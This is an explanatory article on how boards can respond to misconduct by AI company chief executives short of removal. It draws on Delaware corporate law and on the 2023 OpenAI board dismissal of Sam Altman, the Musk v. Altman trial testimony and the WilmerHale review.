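# Graduated responses to the conduct of AI company leaders

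## What counts as a response between tolerance and removal?

Graduated responses to a company leader's conduct are measures of rising severity, from a formal question to removal from office. A board or another supervising body applies them according to what the leader did and how the leader reacts. An intermediate response is any formal measure on that scale that leaves the leader in office or able to return to it. Investigations, demands for information, limits on particular powers, pay cuts, changes of role and periods of leave all qualify. A private conversation does not qualify, because it leaves no record and binds nobody. A dismissal with severance pay does not qualify either, because it removes the leader from office.

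The question matters especially at AI companies. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both adopted unusual corporate structures out of stated concern for safety. Their boards' power to respond to a chief executive's conduct therefore matters to people beyond their shareholders.

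### Who appoints and removes whom

A corporation's shareholders ordinarily elect its directors. Together, the directors form the board, which is legally responsible for the business and appoints officers to run it day to day. The most senior officer is the chief executive. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by two lawyers and a governance scholar, describes the chief executive as the board's delegate, whose performance the board must monitor however valuable that person is. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms typically take board seats in return for investing in young companies. Through those seats, they influence the hiring and firing of senior managers.

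The chair leads the board and, according to Fortune (2023), usually decides when and where it meets. Chair, director and officer are separate positions, even when one person holds all three. Greg Brockman held all three at OpenAI until November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen write that the directors removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president, an officer's post, and that he resigned the same day.

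An independent director neither works for the company nor has close ties to its management. Delaware law also defines a disinterested director more narrowly, as one who has no material stake in the matter before the board and no material relationship with anyone who does. An independent director can still be the wrong person to judge a chief executive who is an old business partner.

A controlling shareholder has enough power to decide who sits on the board. Section 144 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter recognises three forms of control: a majority of the voting power, a right to choose most of the directors, or at least a third of the voting power combined with managerial authority, if the two together give as much power as a majority would. One party can also hold most of the votes while another appoints most of the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic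 Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that when Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust has authority to appoint most of the directors.

### What a Delaware board can and cannot do

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. So are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business in which the Foundation owns about a quarter of the stock, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. So Delaware's General Corporation Law is the natural starting point.

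Section 141 places a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. Section 142 leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules, or to a board resolution consistent with them. A board can therefore pass a resolution that takes the approval of large contracts away from the chief executive without changing their title or pay. If the bylaws grant that power, however, a resolution cannot override them, so they must be amended first. The bylaws or certificate may also require more than a simple majority of directors for some decisions.

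A chief executive who sits on the board can stop the directors from acting without a meeting, because doing so requires every director's consent. The others must then win a vote at a meeting or work through a committee. Section 141 lets the board of a modern Delaware corporation give nearly all of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The committee cannot change the bylaws or approve most matters that legally require a shareholder vote. This section is the legal basis for a special committee, a group of directors without a stake in the matter who investigate or decide on the board's behalf.

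Directors of a stock corporation generally cannot remove a fellow director. Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law gives that power to the holders of a majority of the voting shares, who in most cases need no cause. According to an article on Mondaq, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, reaffirmed this rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), where it struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board. A dismissed chief executive may therefore remain a director and continue to attend and vote at board meetings. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove one unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If a class of stock elects particular directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause.

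Shareholders ordinarily cannot dismiss an officer. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* explains that the court in that 2015 case struck down a bylaw giving them this power because it would interfere with the directors' management of the company, although a certificate of incorporation can grant the power expressly. A controlling shareholder who wants to remove a chief executive must usually replace the directors first. A bylaw cannot prevent this by requiring a supermajority to remove directors. The same court invalidated such a bylaw in *Frechter v. Zier*, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017) describes. This is awkward for a board that restricts a chief executive who also controls the shareholder vote, because the chief executive may be able to remove the directors who imposed the restriction.

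OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only as far as this advances shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires PBC directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute protects a director's balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and not so poor that no person of sound judgement would approve it.

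The Court of Chancery issued its first decision on these duties on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A special committee had negotiated a financing that could raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the shareholders' claims and held that PBC directors cannot aim only for the best value for shareholders. The case did not involve disciplining a chief executive, but the reasoning should help a board that restrains one for safety reasons at some cost to profit. It would not force a reluctant board to act. The public has no claim of its own against the directors, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less) may sue to enforce the balancing duty.

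A nonprofit board works differently because it has no shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that such boards typically choose their own successors and face neither shareholder votes nor shareholder lawsuits. Section 141(j) allows the certificate of a corporation without stock to depart from the usual rules, and it puts a nonprofit's "members" in the place of shareholders. OpenAI's original nonprofit bylaws, adopted in January 2016 and attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), made the directors the members and let the members remove any director with or without cause. Any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice. The bylaws seem inconsistent with the certificate filed a month earlier, which said the corporation would have no members. Fortune reports that in 2023 the nonprofit's directors removed Brockman from the board as well as from his position as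 chair. Even without shareholders, the directors have duties, and OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) binds them to the organisation, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

### Conduct, performance and strategy

Four kinds of leadership conduct call for the responses described here: lack of candour to the board, undisclosed conflicts of interest, bypassing safety procedures, and retaliation against critics.

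Lack of candour includes both false statements and silence about facts that directors would plainly want to know. Directors depend on officers for most of what they know about the company, and section 141(e) protects directors who rely on officers' reports in good faith. A board misled by its chief executive can follow every procedure and still decide wrongly. When OpenAI's directors removed Altman in 2023, they alleged that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, and Stokel-Walker describes the causes of his removal as still contested, although an independent review pointed to a breakdown in trust. CLS Blue Sky Blog's contributors think material concerns about candour could justify termination, so they are serious enough for lesser measures too.

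A leader who stands to gain personally from a company decision has a conflict of interest, which is not misconduct in itself. Delaware's Section 144 generally shields a deal between a company and one of its officers from challenge if the board knows the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If a chief executive hides a stake in a supplier, the directors can't give that informed approval.

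Bypassing safety procedures means evading or overriding a safeguard the company has adopted, for instance by releasing a model before the required tests are complete. It is legitimate to argue in a board meeting that the tests are too slow, or to persuade the board to change them. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, whether by dismissal, demotion or quiet exclusion from meetings. It is hard to prove because companies also dismiss and reassign people for ordinary reasons, and the difference lies in the motive. Retaliation also helps conceal other misconduct, because frightened employees stop reporting it.

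Poor performance and disagreement over strategy are different from misconduct. A chief executive who misses revenue targets may deserve replacement, but a reprimand will not make them more capable. If the board disagrees with the chief executive's strategy, it can set the strategy itself or find someone who believes in it. One rough test is to suppose that the disputed decision turned out well and that the directors would have favoured it anyway. The complaint about performance or strategy would then disappear, but misleading the directors about the decision would still be wrong.

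Real disputes seldom have a single clear cause. Fan and Nguyen cite the OpenAI board's statement about Altman's candour, but also a source who traced the struggle to cultural differences, with Altman and Brockman favouring commercialisation and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his allies favouring the nonprofit mission. An inquiry could have established who told the board what, but it could not have settled a disagreement about the company's direction.

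### What a response does

Intermediate responses obtain information, remove the opportunity for harm, penalise, or signal disapproval. Suppose the chief executive of Harrow Labs, an invented company, tells the board that outside testers have cleared a new model. A tester later mentions to a director that half the tests never ran. To obtain information, the board orders an independent review by people who do not report to the chief executive. That same day it takes over the approval of releases until the review ends, which removes the opportunity for harm. Six weeks later the reviewers find that the chief executive knew about the missing tests. The board cancels the year's bonus as a penalty and signals disapproval in a written reprimand that it shares with senior staff, but the chief executive stays in office throughout.

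Harrow's board restricted release approvals before it knew whether anyone had lied. That was fair, because the restriction was temporary and harm might have occurred before the findings arrived. The board could wait for proof before deciding on the bonus. If it had only cancelled the bonus, the chief executive could still have approved the next model on the same incomplete evidence.

Most measures do more than one job, as the following sorting shows.

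| Measure | Main function | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal written question | Obtains information | Puts the leader's answer on record |
| Independent review | Obtains information | Signals disapproval if staff learn of it |
| Recusal: exclusion from a decision in which the leader has a conflict | Removes opportunity | Very little, where it is routine |
| Reserved power: a decision that needs approval from the board or another named body | Removes opportunity | Brings the board information with each request |
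| Temporary leave | Removes opportunity | Makes it easier for staff to talk to investigators; signals disapproval |
| Loss of the chair | Removes opportunity to control the agenda | Signals disapproval |
| Bonus cut, or clawback (recovery or cancellation of pay already awarded) | Penalises | Signals disapproval if the company publishes it |
| Reprimand | Signals disapproval | Penalises through reputation |

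These side effects can defeat a board's intention. For example, directors may impose leave only to protect an investigation, but employees may still take it as a verdict.

### Responding to a person and stopping a model

Stopping a model does not count as a response to the conduct of the company's leader. A model may be too dangerous to release even if everyone at the company behaved well, and a chief executive may mislead the board about a model that proves harmless.

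Different bodies can also hold different powers. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions and can stop a model release. According to a comparison of versions of OpenAI's structure by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain, the Foundation controls safety and security decisions, has sole power to appoint the public benefit corporation's directors, shares the power to remove them, and has no other control. On that reading, the Foundation can halt a release directly but can restrict or discipline the chief executive only through the directors it appoints.

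In other cases, a board's pay committee may be able to cut a chief executive's bonus but have no say over any release. The power to discipline a chief executive and the power to block a release can't replace each other. If a single model is blocked, the chief executive still has authority over the next one, and if the chief executive loses the power to approve releases, somebody else still has to decide whether the present model is safe.

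## What happened when OpenAI's board went straight to removal?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Nothing in their accounts suggests that they first ordered an independent review, took away any of his powers or put him on leave. He was back in office within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had voted him out, then left the board.

Much of the evidence about the board's reasoning comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit Elon Musk brought in 2024 against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk owns a competing developer, xAI, and most of the witnesses had money at stake or had fallen out with someone in the case. But they testified under oath, and their accounts mostly agree on the order of events.

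### Complaints before October 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reproduces a 2024 interview in which Toner said the directors had no advance notice and learned of the release on Twitter. She testified for the trial that she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for Musk's Neuralink and has four children with him.

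Toner also alleged that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest. She said he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman testified in May 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

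The board could have responded to each complaint with a measure short of removing Altman. After the ChatGPT release, it could have required written notice to the directors before any major product launch. It could have required Altman to list his outside interests and excluded him from decisions about the fund. It could also have asked the employees who ran the safety processes to report directly to the board, so the directors no longer depended on Altman's summaries.

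It is hard to tell how much of this the board tried. Toner says the directors had been working "as best we could to set up better structures, processes", but she does not say what these were or whether the board adopted any of them. McCauley testified the directors had "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. If the work on procedures never produced a formal resolution, Altman had no specific rule to break, so the directors could not later point to a breach.

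Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had considered removing Sam Altman for at least a year. He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". A friendly majority would probably have voted down a restriction too. But even without majority support, a single director can question the chief executive at a meeting and ask for the answer to be recorded in the minutes.

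### The executives and the memo

Toner says that in October 2023 two executives began telling the directors about their own experiences with Altman. She says they described a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots and other documents. Toner did not name them in the interview, but Transformer takes one of them to be Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who played down her concerns after they became public. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had set executives against one another and was at times deceptive. She said her concern was about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

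Sutskever was talking to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and one or all of them asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them. He produced a 52-page memo. On its first page he alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" and wrote that Altman undermined his executives. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination." He sent the memo only to the three directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, the chair.

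Sutskever had checked very little of the memo. Most, and perhaps all, of its screenshots came from Murati. She also gave him its account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run. She attributed that account to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also discussed an internal safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo and what Altman had told Murati about the view of a colleague, Jason Kwon. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon either. He conceded in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it.

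The memo also named people the directors might want to question. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had questioned them, and he recalled no discussion of it with the other directors. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached these people himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He now thought that second-hand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation".

There is some reason to be cautious about these admissions, since they helped OpenAI, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in the company and believed it was probably paying his lawyers. But he was describing his own failings, and he did not take back his criticism of Altman. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view on the safety review. The independent directors also had more than his memo, because executives had spoken to them and sent them documents directly.

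An independent review would have suited this moment better than any other response. Outside lawyers could have interviewed the half-dozen colleagues who appear in the memo and compared their recollections with the screenshots. By Toner's account, the directors discussed the matter for several weeks, so they had time to begin a review. But it would have been hard to keep secret. The chief executive would probably have heard within days that six colleagues were being interviewed about his honesty, so the directors could hardly have investigated properly without either telling him or first removing him from the building.

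The directors could have checked one allegation without outside witnesses. Toner had co-written a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to its competitor Anthropic, and she says that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. But Sutskever thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Wanting Toner to leave was therefore not itself evidence of bad faith, but misrepresenting another director's position would have been. The directors could have compared what Altman had told each of them and then raised the discrepancies with him at a minuted meeting.

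Sutskever was not the only senior employee to keep such notes. In the New Yorker in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by several OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, who had left to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them describing the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz reported that some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. The memos are good evidence that several people who worked closely with him had lost trust in him, but weaker evidence about any single incident unless somebody also asked the other people who were there.

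### Why the directors gave no warning

Toner gives two reasons for going straight to dismissal. The executives had told the board that Altman would not change and that there was "no point in giving him feedback". The directors also expected him to "do everything in his power to undermine the board" as soon as he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. Sutskever likewise kept the memo from Altman because he thought that once Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

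The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because the executives were predicting how Altman would react to something the board had not yet tried. A board resolution carries consequences that feedback from a subordinate does not, so a person who ignores such feedback may still comply with a resolution. Toner's better argument is that the directors no longer trusted Altman, who was their main source of information about the company. After years of such incidents, she says, they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". That rules out any measure that depends on the chief executive's word, such as a promise to report more fully, but not measures that give the board a second source of information.

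The second reason, fear of a counter-attack, supports acting without warning, but a board can impose leave without warning too. The same four directors could have met on the same day, told Altman he was on leave while outside lawyers investigated, and appointed the same acting chief executive. That fear therefore gave them no particular reason to prefer dismissal to leave.

The directors also had trouble explaining their decision. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, quote Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior". She had said in the interview that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any one incident. Such a pattern is hard to demonstrate to people who did not witness it. If the directors had asked Altman formal questions, they would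 have had a record of his answers and the later corrections to show others.

Sutskever has since said that the board rushed the process because its members were inexperienced "in board matters". That can be true even though he had thought about removal for a year and, as *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports, testified at trial that he had spent months gathering evidence. The case against Altman built up slowly in private, and the directors then had only a few weeks between the executives' complaints and the vote.

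### The revolt and the return

The board announced the dismissal on a Friday and made Murati interim chief executive. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, despite her complaints about him, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She texted Altman "Sam this is very bad" when he asked her whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and the message became evidence at the trial.

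Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", but according to the company, more than 95% of them asked for Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had asked the board for clarity and had not demanded Altman's return. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, maintained that Nadella was instrumental in Altman's return.

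Sutskever recalled that the directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. He also recalled that executives told the board the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that Toner replied that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Toner has said that the directors did not want the company to fall apart. At the very least, the directors had no settled plan for who would lead OpenAI after the first few days.

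Toner says that many employees joined the revolt because they expected to profit from a coming sale of shares, that others loved their teams or did not want to lose their jobs, and that those with bad experiences of Altman feared retaliation if he came back. OpenAI presents the employees' letter as a sign of overwhelming support. The number of signatures does not show why people signed. Sutskever, for example, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

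That weekend, the board could still have turned the dismissal into a period of leave, named an outside investigator and set a date for a decision. This would have given staff who feared for the company a decision to wait for. The eventual settlement contained some of the same elements. Altman returned as chief executive but spent some months off the board, and a special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which later found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI therefore used intermediate responses only after the dismissal had failed, when Toner and McCauley were no longer on the board to act on the findings.

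### How Altman and Taylor answer

Altman testified that there was clearly "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", and that there had been a big difference of opinion. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the directors had handled it. When Molo said that people he had done business with called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say so. He described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Asked about McCauley's phrase "toxic culture of lying", he said he was not aware of the accusation in those words.

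The directors say Altman deceived them and he says there were misunderstandings, though both sides could agree about much of what he told them. An investigator can usually establish who knew what and when, but intent is harder to prove. If the board had put its questions in writing in 2022, any incomplete answer he gave later would have been much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, responded to Toner's 2024 interview in a statement that Transformer also reproduces. He said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the matter. According to Taylor, an independent committee conducted an extensive review with WilmerHale and found that the previous board had not removed Altman because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's technology development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and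 partners. He also cited the employees' letter and said the company was focused on its mission.

Taylor's statement fairly answers anyone who believed that the board had discovered a dangerous product or a financial fraud. But Toner's complaint was that Altman had not been honest with the directors, and the conclusions Taylor listed do not contradict it. Toner and McCauley had also objected, in an article for The Economist, that OpenAI had not made the report available to employees, the press or the public. Without the report, outsiders cannot check either side's version against what the investigators found.

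### What the court decided

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business and had enriched themselves unjustly. Much of the trial had little to do with the dismissal, and the events of November 2023 came up mainly as evidence about Altman's honesty.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, came closest of the witnesses to judging what the board should have done. Musk's lawyers had hired him as an expert on nonprofit governance at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 by then. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model later proves safe, and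 that it also cannot accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about it to describe a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

That reply is reasonable, but Schizer's opinion depends on facts that Molo asked him to assume, and Sutskever had already conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had skipped its review. Schizer said that a board may properly discharge a chief executive once it determines that he or she is not advancing the mission. But a board can also refuse to accept conduct without dismissing anyone, for example by taking over the approval of releases while it finds out what happened.

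Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, testified for OpenAI that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak from board experience about what Altman told the earlier directors.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. The dismissal also ended Musk's request, reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), to remove Altman from OpenAI's board.

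Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The first questions on the verdict form were about timing, and once the jurors found that the claims were filed too late, they could skip the questions about what OpenAI's leaders had done. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they also never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

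Musk's lawyers promised to appeal. On 19 May they asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so that they could start the appeal, but the judge had not granted it by mid-August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. Competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing alongside mediation.

Altman kept his posts, and no court has decided whether he deceived the board. Even a verdict for Musk would not have shown that the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because whether someone broke a charitable trust is a separate question from whether he was candid with the board.

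### Which lesser responses needed Altman's cooperation?

The directors expected Altman to resist, so the measures most useful to them were those that would work even if he did.

| Response open in 2023 | Did it need Altman's cooperation? | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions to Altman | Yes, for truthful answers | Staff who could confirm or contradict him |
| Notice to the board before major releases | Yes, if he was the only channel | Product and safety staff who reported directly |
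| Exclusion from decisions about the Startup Fund | Only to disclose his interest | Another person to take the decisions |
| Independent review | Only for his own interview | Witnesses willing to talk, and access to documents |
| Temporary leave | No | An acting chief executive whom staff would follow |
| Cut in pay | No | Pay large enough for the cut to matter |

Pay was the least promising of these because a board cannot take away shares that a chief executive does not have. Altman has repeatedly said that he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, although he confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

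Placing Altman on leave during an independent review looks like the strongest alternative. It would have needed the same four votes as dismissal, unless OpenAI's bylaws set a different rule, and investigators could have interviewed staff while he was away. It would also have been easier to defend, because the directors could have told Murati and the staff that they had received serious complaints, had not yet reached a conclusion and would decide by a certain date. Instead they had to defend a final judgment, much of it based on accounts nobody had checked, to people who wanted reasons immediately.

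Putting Altman on leave might still have failed. He could have called employees as easily from leave as after a dismissal, and Microsoft could have made the same plans to hire them. Employees with shares to sell would have worried about the sale in either case. Murati might have refused to serve as acting chief executive under those terms too. Even the measures that Altman could not block required the staff's cooperation, and the directors did not know how the staff would react.

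Nobody knows whether a formal restriction would have changed Altman's behaviour, because the board never imposed one. The executives, who knew him well, were certain that he would not change. His later months off the board are little evidence either way, because he gave up his seat as part of the agreement for his return, after the staff had shown that they would follow him. His situation then was very different from facing limits set by directors who no longer believed him.

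## How does a board investigate its own chief executive?

A board that doubts its chief executive's honesty has to find out what happened without relying on the chief executive's word, usually through an independent review. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without such a review, and the next board commissioned one from the law firm WilmerHale after he returned.

### Setting up the review

The board first passes a resolution that creates a special committee. The resolution should name the members, let them hire their own lawyers at the company's expense and instruct staff to cooperate. It should also state whether the committee can act on its findings or only recommend a response to the full board. A chief executive who is also a director should not vote on the resolution, and no director whose own conduct is in question should serve on the committee.

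Altman agreed to an internal investigation as one condition of getting his job back at OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). The departing directors had demanded it, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, which summarises the New Yorker's 2026 investigation. The board then had only three members: Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who were new, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Taylor and Summers interviewed "several leading law firms" and picked two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reports.

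OpenAI's boards are larger now, but a committee might still be hard to fill. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), only two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the board of the business. Delaware law doesn't disqualify anyone for sitting on both boards, but it could make a committee look less independent if the chief executive were accused of putting the business ahead of the Foundation's mission.

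The committee should hire the lawyers itself, because a company's general counsel usually reports to the chief executive. It should also avoid any firm that advised on the events under review, because that firm could not credibly judge its own advice. Such advice can itself be in dispute. Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* said the earlier board had followed bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman, although experts put more of the blame on poor governance (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*).

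Even a firm with no such history has a commercial interest, since boards are its customers. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), former federal prosecutor Simon Gaugush calls internal investigations "big business in the legal industry". WilmerHale had just faced criticism for how it prepared two university presidents for a congressional hearing, so it had reason both to be thorough and to keep its new client happy.

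### Scope, documents and witnesses

The committee then sets the scope of the investigation in writing. Investigators limited to a single incident may miss a pattern, but they may never finish if they must examine everything the chief executive has ever done. OpenAI's committee asked for a review of "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman from the board and Altman's termination as chief executive. That wording makes the directors' decision the main subject, with the question of whether Altman had misled them only as background. OpenAI says WilmerHale also evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the earlier board, and others that the firm identified itself. The company did not list these issues, so outsiders can't tell whether they included, for example, Helen Toner's allegation about the OpenAI Startup Fund.

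The board needs to protect documents before the chief executive hears of the inquiry, or on the same day at the latest. The lawyers issue a written order not to delete anything (a "litigation hold"), switch off automatic deletion and copy the relevant accounts and devices. A regulator may also be involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission sent OpenAI a subpoena in December 2023 and asked senior officials to preserve internal documents, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Bloomberg Law.

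Messages designed to disappear, such as Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman, are harder to deal with. In October 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to hand over another "self-deleting" document, known as the Brockman memo. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) quotes the judge's view that Elon Musk's side had no basis to know they could obtain it until Sutskever's deposition. A supposedly deleted document may therefore survive, but investigators won't ask for it unless somebody mentions it, so they should ask every witness what they wrote down and who received it.

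Witnesses take a risk when they talk about someone who can end their careers. The company's lawyers can't fully protect them, because they represent the company, not the employee. In the United States, they normally explain this at the start of an interview in an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The company controls the confidentiality of the conversation and can later choose to disclose what the employee said. A committee can reduce the risk by forbidding retaliation in writing, leaving witnesses' names out of its report, and barring the chief executive from decisions about their jobs and pay until the review ends.

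Altman was back in charge of OpenAI throughout WilmerHale's work. A commenter in the online forum discussion *An OA update* claimed, without giving a source, to have heard that the investigators were not offering confidentiality and had a narrow scope. Even if they were not offering confidentiality, that may reflect only the ordinary limits on what company lawyers can promise. OpenAI says that many employees, as well as current and former directors, cooperated.

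### Deciding what the evidence proves

A board's own review is not bound by the standard of proof used in civil courts (generally "more likely than not") or criminal courts ("beyond reasonable doubt"), so the committee should choose a standard before the evidence comes in. Workplace investigations commonly use "more likely than not". The board can sensibly require less proof before imposing a short restriction and more before taking away several years' pay. OpenAI has not said which standard WilmerHale applied.

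The investigators should put the allegations to the chief executive and record the answers before they reach conclusions. They should also separate what the chief executive did from what the board ought to do about it. Lawyers can establish what happened from documents and interviews, but the directors must judge how to respond, weighing both the company's interests and its stated purpose.

The report goes to the committee, which usually shares it with the full board, excluding the chief executive. Delaware courts generally hold that directors are entitled to see the legal advice their company receives, so a chief executive who sits on the board could use that rule to read the investigators' work. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery explained that a board can prevent this by openly forming a special committee with its own lawyers.

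### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale's review took three months. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the earlier board's advisers and other witnesses. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary of a few paragraphs.

According to that summary, a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board led to the dismissal. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

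Those last two findings are compatible, because a board may be free to dismiss someone without being obliged to. Conduct that does not require removal could be blameless, or it could warrant a reprimand, a period of leave or the loss of some powers. OpenAI published no finding on whether any of these measures would have been appropriate.

According to OpenAI, the firm also concluded that the earlier board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons. So the firm accepted that the directors acted because they thought Altman had not been candid. OpenAI did not publish an answer on whether they were right about him.

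People have also overinterpreted the published finding that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal. The finding is about the directors' motives, and a chief executive can mislead a board about a safety process but be dismissed for another reason. Yet an analyst quoted by CIO Dive took the review to have cleared Altman of allegations that he pushed staff to circumvent safety.

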